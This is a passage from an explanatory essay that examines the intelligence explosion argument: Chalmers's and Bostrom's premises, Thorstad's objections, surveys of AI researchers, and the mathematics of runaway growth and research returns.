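The second premise depends on how people reach human-level AI. Chalmers argues that they will probably use an extendible method, one they can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but he points out that people can't easily improve it to produce geniuses. Brain simulation has a similar limitation, because once the copy is accurate, refining it further won't make it more intelligent. Machine learning looks more promising, since engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer.

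Developers built today's leading systems with machine learning and have extended the method many times. This supports the premise better than anything Chalmers could cite in 2010. But much of these systems' success came from training on human writing, and people may struggle to provide useful examples for a system that is better than they are.

The obvious substitute is to train models on their own output. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) warns against treating this as self-improvement. A model trained on its predecessor's output will differ from it, but the change "may be useful, neutral or destructive".

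Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, trace a similar worry to von Neumann, who thought that machines below a critical complexity could build only machines simpler than themselves, but that above it the process, "if properly arranged, can become explosive". They suggest that self-improving AI faces a comparable threshold. To cross it, a system would need a sufficiently complete description of its own workings that it could use to redesign itself, and they find no evidence that current language models have one.

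Experiments give this some support. When a model repeatedly criticises and revises its own answers, they usually stop improving after a few rounds and can get worse without outside feedback. Models trained on their predecessors' output also tend to lose variety over successive generations, a problem known as model collapse.

These results are strong evidence against a model improving itself in isolation, but Good's argument doesn't require isolation. Human engineers improve AI without a complete description of their own brains, because they can build a new system and test it. An AI doing research could work the same way. Chan and colleagues note that recent progress in mathematics and coding has come from models that learn from whether their own attempts succeed. AI research suits this approach fairly well, because an AI agent can change a training program and quickly measure the effect.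 Biology suits it less, because feedback is slower and more expensive. So the method can be extended to activities that have good tests, which may not include every activity in Good's definition.

### Proportional gains

To support the third premise, Chalmers has to rule out gains that shrink with each generation, as in the sequence 10%, 5%, 2.5%. He uses his "proportionality thesis", which holds that whenever intelligence rises, the ability to design intelligent systems rises in proportion. If one machine is 10% more intelligent than another, the best machine it can design is also at least 10% more intelligent than the best the other can design. If the thesis is true, the gains never shrink, and enough generations will reach any level of intelligence.

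Chalmers calls this the most crucial assumption in the argument and the most promising place to resist it. It could fail because intelligence has an upper limit, because returns diminish, or because more intelligent systems are not always better designers. He therefore argues that the assumption only has to hold for one type of system that people can build, over the limited number of generations needed to reach superintelligence.

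Chalmers also restates the argument without intelligence, for readers who doubt that the word names a single quality. This version needs only an ability that can be used to improve itself, such as programming, where better programmers can create programs that are better still at programming. Other abilities would also rise if they were linked to programming, but those that were not might be left behind. He finds it more plausible that the capacity for science would rise in this way than that the capacity for happiness would.

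His evidence for proportionality is thin. He points out that a relatively small difference in design ability, such as the one between Alan Turing and an average person, led to the difference between a computer and "nothing of importance".

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, makes two good objections to this example. The first is that it is a single observation from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries were still plentiful, so it can't show that returns hold up over many rounds of improvement. The second is that intelligence and design ability are different, since some of Turing's contemporaries were presumably more intelligent than he was but far less able to design a computer.

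The programming version avoids the second objection but not the first. Claiming that Turing was only slightly better at design than other people doesn't help, because his inventions suggest he was much better. The proportionality thesis could still be true, but the Turing example doesn't support it. The thesis's defenders need measurements of how much AI progress a given increase in research effort produces, which nobody had in 2010. Chan and colleagues cite early estimates that favour an explosion once AI does all the research, though the uncertainty is large.

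### Bostrom's equation

Nick Bostrom treated the problem as one of effort against resistance in *Superintelligence* (2014), the book that did most to bring the argument to a wide readership. As Thorstad sets out the book's central equation:

rate of intelligence change = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of design effort, weighted by its quality, that goes into improving a system. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort it takes to raise the system's intelligence by one unit. An intelligence explosion requires high optimisation power while recalcitrance is low.

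Once a machine does its own design work, its effort should grow with its intelligence. If the effort is proportional to intelligence and recalcitrance stays the same, intelligence grows exponentially, perhaps at a modest rate. Bostrom got faster growth by assuming that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, so that a system twice as intelligent is half as hard to improve by one more unit. Because that system also applies twice the effort, it improves four times as fast.

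He based this assumption on the history of computing. If a system's capacity doubles every 18 months while designers put in a constant effort, the same effort produces a larger gain each time, so recalcitrance must be falling. He then added the machine's own effort to the model. Intelligence now doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold shortly before month 18 and becomes infinite at month 18. The figures are the same if the machine starts by contributing exactly as much effort as its human designers.

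Thorstad replies that the effort was never constant. According to the economic research he cites, the effort needed to keep Moore's law going rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. He also denies that doubling a computer's capacity doubles its intelligence. He is right that this history doesn't show falling recalcitrance, so Bostrom's 18-month figure has little support.

But rising difficulty doesn't rule out an explosion. As a commenter argued under *Summary*, an Effective Altruism Forum digest of Thorstad's paper, progress can accelerate even if each doubling is harder than the last, as long as the supply of research grows faster than the difficulty. Under Moore's law, for example, the effort per doubling rose eighteenfold while the number of transistors on a chip rose about three-million-fold (a doubling every two years for 43 years). If chips had been doing the research, in proportion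 to their capacity, the supply of research would have grown much faster than the difficulty. However, they would also have needed factories and experiments, which don't speed up just because the researchers do.

Bostrom gave several other reasons to expect low recalcitrance. Thorstad accepts that engineers might quickly improve the first simulated brain, give a system more to read, or run it on more hardware, but sees no sign that such gains would continue long enough. He regards it as a hope without evidence that a single clever programming idea might produce superintelligence, or that systems might improve rapidly once their general reasoning was good enough to apply to themselves.

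Bostrom expected AI systems to gain a great deal from reading more, but Thorstad saw no reason to think that absorbing the whole Library of Congress would suddenly produce superintelligence. Language models have since gained a great deal from learning from enormous collections of text, but the gains took years and required huge increases in computing power.

### Thorstad's case against explosive growth

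Apart from these replies, Thorstad gives five reasons to doubt the growth that the hypothesis requires. He targets a strong version, in which machine intelligence grows at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude above ours. He allows that this is physically possible, but thinks its defenders have not justified much confidence in it.

He begins by arguing that sustained growth of this kind would be extraordinary, so the claim needs extraordinary evidence. The same forum commenter replied that economic growth has accelerated over the very long run, so expecting more acceleration is not extraordinary. This reply is only partly convincing, because although growth has sped up enormously in the past, it has not done so for about half a century. The burden of proof also depends on the claim, since believing in a temporary speed-up in AI research takes far less evidence than believing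 in a mind as far beyond ours as ours is beyond a mouse's.

Thorstad's second reason is that good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. He adds that this difficulty comes from the problems rather than the people working on them, so machines would face it too. As with Moore's law, the outcome depends on whether the supply of research grows faster than the difficulty.

Thorstad's third reason is bottlenecks. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but can't speed up the rest, the whole process will never run more than ten times as fast. He concludes that one bottleneck would be enough to halt an intelligence explosion, but his example shows a limit on speed, not an end to growth. At ten times today's pace, AI research would make a year's progress in about five weeks. If half of the work couldn't be sped up, research would go at most twice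 as fast, which few people would call an explosion.

The fourth reason is that physical limits, such as energy and the size of atoms, eventually stop any growth process. Chalmers agrees, but sees little reason to think that human brains are close to those limits, since it would be surprising if evolution had recently stopped near the maximum. Physical limits rule out infinite intelligence, but they don't show that machines must stop near the human level. Ord adds that growth could still stall well below the ultimate limits because of the hardware, algorithms or training data in use.

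Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the search for underground oil, exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in performance. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. If intelligence lags so far behind computing power, explosive growth in intelligence would require even faster growth in computing power.

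### The choice of scale

Chess shows the flaw in that last argument. Players and programs receive an Elo rating, which rises when they beat strong opponents. Chess programs' ratings have risen roughly linearly, but the Elo scale is logarithmic. Every 400 points of difference multiplies the odds of winning (counting a draw as half a win) by ten, so a player rated 400 points above an opponent has odds of 10 to 1, and one rated 800 points above has odds of 100 to 1.

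A program that gains 100 points a year therefore multiplies its odds against a fixed opponent by about 1.8 each year. After twenty years it has gained 2,000 points, and its odds are 100,000 times better. Ord points out that this growth in odds is exponential progress. The same games can be described as linear progress in points or exponential progress in odds, and there may be no fact about which description is right.

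Thorstad invites his opponents to produce a plausible measure of performance that has risen exponentially, and the odds of winning at chess are such a measure. But this doesn't prove that intelligence is exploding, any more than Elo ratings prove that it is growing slowly. The choice of scale also affects Chalmers's percentages. The zero point of the Elo scale is arbitrary, so a "10% increase" in a rating has no definite meaning. Chalmers concedes that for any measure on which his argument works, there is almost certainly a rescaled one on which it fails. He asks readers to use a measure that fits their intuitions about intelligence, but those intuitions are not precise enough to settle whether returns are diminishing.

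Some claims remain true when the scale of measurement changes. If one system beats another on every test, it does so on any scale that preserves the order of their scores. Ord shows that a finite-time singularity, meaning growth to infinity by a definite date, is also unaffected by switching between a quantity and its logarithm, because both become infinite at the same time. Super-exponential growth can disappear in that switch, because a quantity can grow faster than exponentially while its logarithm does not.

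Scales with an upper limit are an exception. If an AI system makes fewer and fewer mistakes until it makes none, the average time between its mistakes goes to infinity, while the share of tasks it gets right rises only to 100%. Ord gives this as an example of a measure that could become infinite without anything impossible happening, and without the system becoming more intelligent than a person in other ways.

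Because of these problems, much recent work avoids measuring intelligence. Chan and colleagues count research labour instead. In their version of the argument, AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, which produces better AI systems, which enlarge the workforce again. Once AI does all the research, this workforce would grow a hundredfold within months or years, even if efficiency kept improving only at today's pace. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

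Labour is a much better unit than intelligence because it can be compared with the work of human researchers, but it measures something different. Ord calls the result a "labour explosion" and considers it something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent. A vast number of human-level researchers would probably speed up science greatly. It is still an open question whether they could build a mind as far above them in intelligence as they are above mice, so the labour argument supports rapid progress better than it supports AI++.

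### Strong and weak versions

Thorstad uses a very demanding standard for an explosion. He says that exponential growth is often too slow to count, and his example is intelligence that doubles every two years, which would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold. Most people would regard that growth as the most important event of their lives, if a thousandfold increase in intelligence means anything.

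Another participant in the forum discussion asked why the growth has to last, since a few days might be enough. Thorstad answered that short-lived acceleration would resemble population growth between 1800 and 2000, which was impressive but hardly a break in history. The questioner thought that the break comes when humans are no longer the most intelligent beings on Earth, however long the growth continues afterwards. This seems right if machines pass us in most respects. Thorstad's condition that growth must last matters more for claims about godlike machines, which require growth through many orders of magnitude.

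*What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, a response to the philosophical critics, rejects the most extreme scenarios as highly improbable but defends the weaker claim that recursive self-improvement could quickly change the abilities of AI models enough to matter for safety. None of Thorstad's five reasons is strong enough to rule this out.

Thorstad is suspicious of such moves. A theme of his October 2025 interview for Into AI Safety, *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, is that people retreat to weaker versions when challenged. The complaint is fair when they defend the weak version and then draw conclusions that need the strong one, such as that a single machine will overpower the world within days. It doesn't apply to Chan and colleagues, who define an intelligence explosion from the start as AI compressing years of its own progress into months or less.

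### How many researchers accept the argument

Katja Grace and colleagues have asked AI researchers three times how likely a version of the argument is to be broadly correct. In this version, if AI does nearly all research and development, improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, including further progress in AI, and this feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years.

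*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gives the results of the first survey, from 2016. Of the researchers who answered, 29% chose "quite likely" (12%) or "likely" (17%), 21% thought the chances were about even, and 50% chose "unlikely" (24%) or "quite unlikely" (26%).

The newest survey to repeat the question ran in October 2023. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report that the median answer was an "even chance" (41–60%), as it had been in 2022. Each participant saw only some of the questions, and 299 answered this one, according to the paper's 2024 preprint. The preprint also says that a majority of respondents since 2016 had rated the argument at least as likely as not to be correct. Opinion was therefore divided, with no sign of a large shift by 2023.

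Respondents were more cautious about timing when asked two related questions. The median respondent gave a 20% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of machines outperforming people at every task, and an 80% chance within thirty years. The median chance that AI would be vastly better than people at all professions was 10% within two years of that point and 60% within thirty. Grace and colleagues conclude that, overall, the median participant did not expect an intelligence explosion but took the possibility seriously. Many researchers seem to think that a feedback loop will transform technology over decades, which fits Chalmers's timetable but not Bostrom's 18 months.

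All of these answers date from before AI began to write most of the code at leading AI companies. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers, held in August and September 2025. The interviews covered a more extreme explosion, in which each AI develops the next one faster and better than the last, until its capabilities grow beyond our comprehension. Academics were more sceptical of this than staff at the leading AI companies. The staff see the newest systems first, but they also have careers and often money invested in the technology. The sample of 25 selected people can't show what the field as a whole believes.

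## The mathematics of runaway growth

Good's reasoning does not specify how large each improvement is or how long it takes. A growth equation sets both by assumption, and the consequences then follow exactly. The assumption may not fit AI research, and most people who use these equations expect them to fail before growth becomes infinite. The equations are still useful because they show what runaway growth would require and how hard it would be to recognise while it was happening.

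### The growth exponent

Suppose A measures an AI system's capability, for example the amount of research it can do on a given computer. The standard model of the feedback loop is:

rate of improvement = k × A^p

The constant k sets the overall pace. The growth exponent p describes how strongly capability feeds back into its own growth. If p is 0, a better system improves no faster than a worse one. If p is 1, doubling A doubles the rate of improvement, and if p is 2, doubling A quadruples it. In AI research, p depends on whether research effort grows faster than new ideas become harder to find.

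If A starts at 1 and k is 1 per year, the outcomes are:

| p | A after 1 year | A after 5 years | A after 10 years | A becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 6 | 11 | Never |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 12.25 | 36 | Never |
| 1 | 2.7 | 148 | 22,000 | Never |
| 1.1 | 2.9 | 1,024 | – | At 10 years |
| 1.5 | 4 | – | – | At 2 years |

When p is below 1, A keeps growing but its percentage growth rate falls. When p is 1, the percentage rate stays constant, which is exponential growth. When p is above 1, the percentage rate rises along with A, and A becomes infinite at a definite date. With p at 1.1 instead of 1, A is barely larger after one year but seven times as large after five.

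The date of the infinity comes from adding up time. At level A, a small gain dA takes a time of dA/(k × A^p). Adding these times from the starting level A₀ all the way up to infinity gives:

t* = ∫ dA/(k × A^p) = 1 / [(p − 1) × k × A₀^(p − 1)]

This holds for p above 1. If A₀ and k are both 1, it reduces to 1/(p − 1), which is 2 years for p = 1.5 and 10 years for p = 1.1. If p is 1 or less, the times add up to infinity, so A never becomes infinite.

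The same result is easier to picture as a series of doublings. Each doubling requires twice the gain of the one before, but improvement is 2^p times as fast, so the doubling takes 2^(1 − p) times as long. For p = 1.5, that is about 71%. The first doubling takes seven months, the second five, the third three and a half, and the whole infinite series takes 24 months. For p = 1, every doubling takes equally long, so an infinite series of them would never finish.

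Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, wrote the exponent as (n + 1)/n and found that the infinity occurs at time n. With an exponent of 1.01 it is 100 years away, and with 1.001 it is 1,000 years away. The date moves further into the future as the exponent approaches 1, but the infinity disappears only when the exponent equals 1. Moravec was surprised that an exponent of 2 was enough to produce an infinity.

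Fairly modest assumptions can give an exponent of 2. An earlier note, *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999), assumes that the power of each computer rises in proportion to the world's knowledge, and that the number of computers does too. Total computing power then rises as the square of knowledge. If computers produce new knowledge in proportion to their total power, knowledge becomes infinite in finite time, even though each assumed relationship is linear.

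Kremer's population data provide a test of the formula. If the growth rate is proportional to the population, the number of people added each year is proportional to its square, so p = 2. With his figure of half a percentage point of extra growth per billion people, and about three billion people in 1960, the formula has the population becoming infinite after 1/(0.005 × 3), or about 67 years, around 2027. This is close to von Foerster's date of November 2026. The growth rate peaked in the 1960s, but the population stayed close to the curve until about 1990. By 2000 it was about 6.1 billion, compared with the formula's 7.4 billion.

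### Faster than exponential without an infinity

In the standard model, growth that is faster than exponential always leads to an infinity, because p is either above 1 or not. Ord shows that this is a result of choosing a power of A, and that it doesn't hold for feedback in general. He replaces k × A^p with any function f(A) that stays positive. The time needed to climb from A₀ to infinity is then:

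t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to infinity

A becomes infinite at a finite date only if this total is finite. Ord calls this the blow-up condition. Super-exponential growth requires only that the percentage growth rate, f(A)/A, rises without limit.

The function A × log(A), using the natural logarithm, meets the second requirement but not the first. The percentage growth rate is log(A), which keeps rising, so A eventually overtakes every exponential. But the time needed to reach a level L depends on log(log(L)), which rises extremely slowly but without limit, so A is finite on every date. If A starts at 2 and time is in years, A reaches about 7 after one year, 168 after two, 1.1 million after three and 27 quadrillion after four, and it passes 10^100 before the end of the sixth year.

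Squaring the logarithm, so that f(A) = A × log(A)², restores the infinity, and a quantity that starts at 2 becomes infinite after about 17 months. Moravec had already found in 2003 that multiplying by a logarithm gave a "vastly fast double exponential" without an infinity, and that squaring the logarithm produced one again. He then also multiplied by the logarithm of the logarithm, and by the logarithm of that. Each extra factor made growth faster without making it infinite, but raising the last factor to any power above 1 brought the infinity back.

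*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) also reserves the word "singularity" for capability that becomes infinite at a finite date, and distinguishes this from faster-than-exponential growth that approaches infinity only as time does. However, *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that people commonly call any rapid AI take-off "the Singularity", including those whose equations don't reach infinity at a finite date.

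Ord thinks A × log(A) could plausibly describe AI research if the two factors had different sources. For example, A could be the number of AI researchers, each of whom becomes slightly more productive as the total grows because they benefit from one another's results. If that benefit rises with the logarithm of their number, the total rate of improvement is proportional to A × log(A). Ord concedes that the range of functions between exponential growth and growth that reaches infinity in finite time is narrow, and that a modest increase in the difficulty of research would push the process out of that range.

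Kurzweil had suggested the same formula in a 2003 exchange with Vinge and Moravec. He too preferred it to a power of A because it avoids the infinity, and he believed historical data already showed growth of this type. According to Ord, Kurzweil is the person most closely associated with the singularity, yet he considered a mathematical singularity unlikely. He found it hard to explain how there could be "infinite knowledge, or infinite information processing, from a finite world".

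### Improvement in rounds

All these equations assume that an improvement starts to help as soon as it exists. In practice, developers have to design, train and test a better system before it can work on the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the "generation time", a term he borrows from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions.

Suppose improvement comes in yearly rounds, with p = 1.5 and k = 1 as before. In each round, A gains A^1.5. It goes from 1 to 2, then to 4.8, 15.4, 76, 740 and about 21,000. The continuous equation reached infinity after two years, but this version reaches only 4.8 by then. It still grows faster than any exponential, and after ten rounds A is about 10^22.

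A never becomes infinite, though, even if a faster-growing function replaces A^1.5, because only a finite number of rounds can finish before any given date and each adds a finite amount. If A gains e^A in each round, for example, it is still finite after n rounds, although its size is a tower of exponents about n levels high.

Companies run many projects at once rather than working in rounds, so improvements arrive almost continuously. The result still holds because it depends on the delay, which overlapping projects don't remove. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a model in which AI progress is continuous but each improvement adds to the research workforce only after a fixed deployment time.

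Their proof covers one deployment delay at a time. Suppose deployment takes three months. During the first three months, the workforce depends only on systems that already existed, so it can make only finite progress. During the next three months, it depends on systems developed in the first three, whose capability is also finite, and so on. Capability is therefore finite on every date, no matter how high the returns to research are.

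Growth in the model is still very fast. With a three-month delay and the returns to research that Li and colleagues took from Chan and colleagues' central estimates, the logarithm of A (roughly, its number of digits) eventually doubles about every six and a half months. The proof also assumes that all feedback passes through the delay, so it doesn't apply to a system with a second, instant feedback channel.

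### What an infinity requires

A fixed generation time rules out an infinity, and so does any lower limit on it. The remaining possibility is a loop that keeps getting shorter. To cover this, Ord gives each round its own length and its own gain in capability. He then proves that A becomes infinite at a finite date if and only if both of these conditions hold:

- the lengths of all the rounds add up to a finite total;
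- the gains from all the rounds add up to more than any finite amount.

Ord calls the first one the Zeno condition because it allows infinitely many steps in a finite time, as in Zeno's paradoxes of motion. He calls the second the boundlessness condition.

Both conditions are necessary. If the lengths have no finite total, only finitely many rounds finish before any date, and those rounds add only a finite amount. If the gains have a finite total, A stays below some limit however many rounds there are. The conditions are also sufficient. If both hold, the total gain eventually exceeds any level we choose, so some round takes A past that level permanently, and that round ends before the finite total time is up. Since this is true of every level, A has no finite value at the end of that time.

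A generation time that shrinks towards zero doesn't necessarily meet the Zeno condition. If the rounds last 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total time grows without limit, because 1/3 and 1/4 add up to more than 1/2, as do the next four terms, the next eight, and so on. About 12,000 rounds fit into the first ten years, and the number completed by any later date is also finite. If the rounds instead last 1 year, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, infinitely many of them take only about 20 months.

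The two conditions are independent, so exceeding one by a wide margin doesn't make up for failing the other. Ord gives the example of a system that multiplies its capability by 2^A in every round. If the nth round takes 1/n years, its capability never becomes infinite. But the capability of a system that adds only 1/n in the nth round does become infinite if that round takes 1/n^1.01 years.

The second system also shows that an infinity doesn't guarantee fast growth. If its capability starts at 1, it becomes infinite after about 101 years, but a year earlier it has only reached about 460. Something that grew by 10% a year would have grown 13,000-fold by then. In its final moment, the second system would also have to complete about 10^200 rounds, which no physical process could do.

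### Solomonoff's model with a three-month floor

Ray Solomonoff, who had worked on the theory of machine learning since the 1950s, described a loop of this kind in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), forty years before AI companies began building one. He observed that the human computer science community was halving the cost of computing about every four years. He reasoned that adding an artificial community of the same size would double the speed of the work, so the cost would halve in two years instead. The lower cost would then make more artificial scientists affordable.

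Ord uses a simpler version, in which AI researchers provide all the labour behind Moore's law. Whenever computers double in speed, the researchers running on them work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes half as long. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year and the third six months. All the doublings together take 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years. The doubling times have a finite sum and the speed doubles infinitely often, so both of Ord's conditions hold.

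Solomonoff's own equations include spending. If one year's budget could buy, at the starting price, machines equal to the whole human computer science community, the infinity came after about four and a half years. With a tenth of that budget, it came after about 11 years, and with a hundredth, after about 21 and a half. Cutting the budget a hundredfold made the wait less than five times as long, because most of the growth came from falling prices rather than spending.

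He did not believe in the infinity himself. He wrote that infinities in science usually mean the equations are breaking down, and he identified the continued fall in computing costs as the critical assumption. He still thought a hundredfold expansion of the scientific community within those 11 years was very likely. He compared the effect to introducing a century's worth of inventions, from relativity and the automobile to the fusion bomb, in a single year.

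Now suppose that no doubling can take less than three months, perhaps because producing a new chip takes at least that long. The doublings then take 24 months, 12, 6, 3, 3, 3 and so on. After 45 months, computers are 16 times as fast as at the start. From then on, their speed doubles every three months, which is ordinary exponential growth at a rate of 16-fold a year.

After four years, when the original model reaches infinity, computers are 32 times as fast as at the start. After ten years they are over 500 million times as fast, whereas steady doubling every two years would have made them 32 times as fast. With the floor, speed never becomes infinite, but the change is still far greater than any in the history of technology.

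The growth becomes exponential because each round multiplies speed by the same factor. If each round instead added a fixed amount, growth under the floor would become linear. If the factor kept rising, growth would remain super-exponential, as in the example with yearly rounds.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) finds a related limit. It defines a reproduction number for AI research, similar to the one epidemiologists use for infections. The number compares how much an improvement boosts later research with how quickly research gets harder. Above 1, the effect of a small improvement grows from one development cycle to the next, and below 1 it fades. If the number is 2 and a cycle takes three months, the effect can at most double every three months. More chips and researchers bring the process closer to that limit, but only a shorter cycle can raise it.

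The floor on loop length is an assumption, but Ord thinks some floor is very likely, even though AI might shorten any loop considerably. The loops in AI development vary enormously in length. Designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades, developing a better training method takes months, and an AI agent can redesign the software around it in seconds. The fastest loops affect only a small part of what makes a system good at research, so Ord expects their gains to run out quickly unless the slower parts improve too.

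### The phases of an explosion

On this basis, Ord describes how a real intelligence explosion might unfold. At first, human researchers drive progress and capability grows exponentially at a human pace. As AI takes over more of the work, the generation time falls towards machine speeds and the growth rate climbs, making growth super-exponential. Once the generation time can't fall much further, growth continues at a steady but far higher rate. Finally, capability levels off as it approaches some ceiling, set for example by the available hardware or training data.

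The growth rate of the process therefore stops rising first, and its capability stops rising later. *From AGI to ASI* likewise predicts that real-world conditions will bring growth rates down well before capability could become infinite, producing an S-shaped curve.

An equation with an infinity in it could still best describe the super-exponential phase, for instance if each loop were 10% shorter than the last. Ord argues that such a model can succeed even if it fits only briefly, because capability might rise by many orders of magnitude in that time. It will probably stop fitting sooner than an exponential model would, but not necessarily at a lower level of capability.

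Growth could still be dangerous without becoming infinite. If AI only sped up research tenfold, leaving the shape of the curve unchanged, each year would bring a decade of progress at the human pace. Safety research and public institutions might not keep up.

### Why growth rates can't prove that a singularity is coming

Rising growth rates are not good evidence of a finite-time singularity. Ord gives the example of a measure that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If the pattern continued, the measure would follow the formula e^(0.05t²), where t is the number of months, and would be finite on every future date.

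The blow-up condition depends on f(A) at every level up to infinity, but observers can measure f(A) only over the range that AI has already covered. Any finite stretch of data could be followed by growth to infinity, steady exponential growth or a plateau. An estimate of p above 1 is some evidence for an explosion, as Ord accepts, but predicting one also requires a strong assumption about the shape of the curve.

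A small error in an exponent near 1 can also change whether A ever becomes infinite. If A starts at 1 and k is 1 per year, exponents of 0.99, 1 and 1.01 give values of 132, 148 and 169 after five years. Existing measures of AI capability are far too rough to tell these curves apart at that point. But with an exponent of 1.01, A becomes infinite after 100 years, while it always remains finite with the other two.

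Runaway growth may also be hard to detect until the infinity is close. In one of Moravec's 1999 models, people add to knowledge at a steady pace, computers add more in proportion to their speed, and each addition to knowledge multiplies that speed. Suppose computer speed would double every two years if people did all the research. Ten years before their speed becomes infinite, computers are only 3% faster than they would be on that trend. They are a third faster four years before, and twice as fast two years before.

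Li and colleagues calculated how much data an ideal observer would need to tell accelerating growth from steady growth. In their model, improvements arrive at random moments. The observer sees every one and knows both the normal rate of arrival and exactly how much each improvement would speed up the next if the process were accelerating. If the speed-up is 1% per improvement, the observer needs roughly 70 improvements to get the chance of error down to 5%. By then, about half of the expected time to the infinity has passed. If the observer doesn't know the size of the speed-up, no fixed number of improvements is always enough, because a sufficiently weak acceleration looks just like steady growth.

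Even an observer who was certain that the explosion was under way could not predict precisely when capability would become infinite. Suppose that p is 1.39, an illustrative value that Li and colleagues derive from Chan and colleagues' estimates, and that each improvement doubles capability. The infinity is then, on average, 4.2 times as far away as the next doubling, with a 90% chance of being between 2.1 and 7.1 times as far. These multiples are the same at every stage, so the uncertainty shrinks in calendar time but not as a proportion of the time left. If the next doubling is due in a year, the range is about two to seven years, and if it is due in a month, about two to seven months.

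If the exponent is unknown and might be anywhere above 1, including very slightly above, the average waiting time is infinite, even though the growing quantity is certain to reach infinity in a finite time. The few cases with an exponent close to 1 take so long to get there that they dominate the average.

Generation time might be a more useful sign. Ord suggests that leading AI companies should report how long their development cycles take, especially the main stages of training. A falling generation time would not prove that an infinity was coming either, but a firm lower limit would rule one out. Burtsev similarly argues that rapid progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of self-amplifying research. A company can move fast by spending more on people and computers, and research that has only just begun to amplify itself may look like ordinary progress. He would instead estimate,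 over successive development cycles, how much each improvement helps the next and how quickly research is getting harder.

### Infinities that come from the measure

Some measures, such as the average time between an AI system's mistakes, can become infinite even when the system improves at a steady rate. Suppose a system fails at 10% of its tasks, and the failure rate falls by one percentage point a month. The average number of tasks per failure starts at 10. It is 20 after five months, 100 after nine, and infinite after ten, when the system stops failing. Over the same ten months, the system's success rate rises in a straight line from 90% to 100%.

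The number of tasks per failure follows the standard growth equation exactly, with an exponent of 2. Someone who plotted only that number would find super-exponential growth and could correctly predict when it would become infinite. But this growth doesn't require a feedback loop, because human engineers could have removed the faults at a steady pace. An exponent above 1 in a measure of performance is therefore not enough to show that a system is driving its own improvement.

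Ord compares such cases to infinities in the physics of black holes. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole contained an infinity at the event horizon. Physicists took decades to establish that it came from his choice of coordinates and disappeared in others. The infinity at the centre of the black hole remained whichever coordinates they chose. An infinite time between failures is like the one at the event horizon, since it disappears when the same system is measured differently.

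The choice of measure also matters when one ability improves without limit and others don't. AI researchers often track computational efficiency, or how much useful work a system gets from a given amount of computing. Ord points out that even unlimited computing power might not help today's methods much with tasks whose answers nobody can score reliably. Efficiency could then go to infinity in a mathematical model while the AI system remained worse than people at some kinds of thinking.

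He raises a similar doubt about one of the most widely used measures of AI progress, the time horizon published by the research organisation METR. It measures a system's ability by how long a skilled person would take to do the computer tasks the system can complete. The horizon has grown at least exponentially in recent years, and on some readings faster. A system with an infinite horizon would be perfectly reliable at tasks of any length like those in the test. But it might still be unable to keep learning from experience as people do, and another system might solve much harder problems with far less computing.

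## Whether research returns can sustain the loop

In AI research, the growth exponent depends on whether better AI adds to the supply of researchers faster than new ideas become harder to find. For decades, economists have studied how quickly ideas get harder to find in farming, medicine and computing, and many recent models of an intelligence explosion use an equation from this research.

### Jones's equation

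The equation comes from the economist Charles Jones, in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995). Earlier models had implied that more researchers would mean faster economic growth. However, the number of scientists and engineers doing research in the United States had risen about fivefold between 1950 and the late 1980s, and growth had not sped up. In the form that Ord uses, Jones's equation is:

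rate of improvement = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

A is the level of technology. For AI, it usually means how efficiently the software uses computing power (software efficiency). L is the number of researchers, and δ is their basic productivity.

The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. It is usually below 1, because researchers working at the same time partly repeat one another's work and have to coordinate. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a fixed group of researchers improves the technology by the same percentage every year. If β is above 0, that percentage falls as the technology advances.

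Steady exponential growth therefore requires a growing workforce. If the number of researchers grows at a constant rate, the technology eventually grows at λ/β times that rate, a multiple called the returns ratio, r. If r is 2, the technology doubles twice for each doubling of research effort. Economists can estimate r from the growth rates of the technology and the research effort, but they can't determine λ and β separately from those rates alone.

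### When AI does the research

Now suppose that AI does all the research. The number of AI researchers that a company can run is its computing power, C, multiplied by its software efficiency, A. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many researchers. Putting C × A in place of L gives:

rate of improvement = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

If computing power stays fixed, this is the standard growth equation with p = 1 + λ − β. Both p and the ratio r = λ/β are above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β, but they are generally different numbers. The notation can be confusing because Ord uses the letter r for p, while other authors use it for λ/β.

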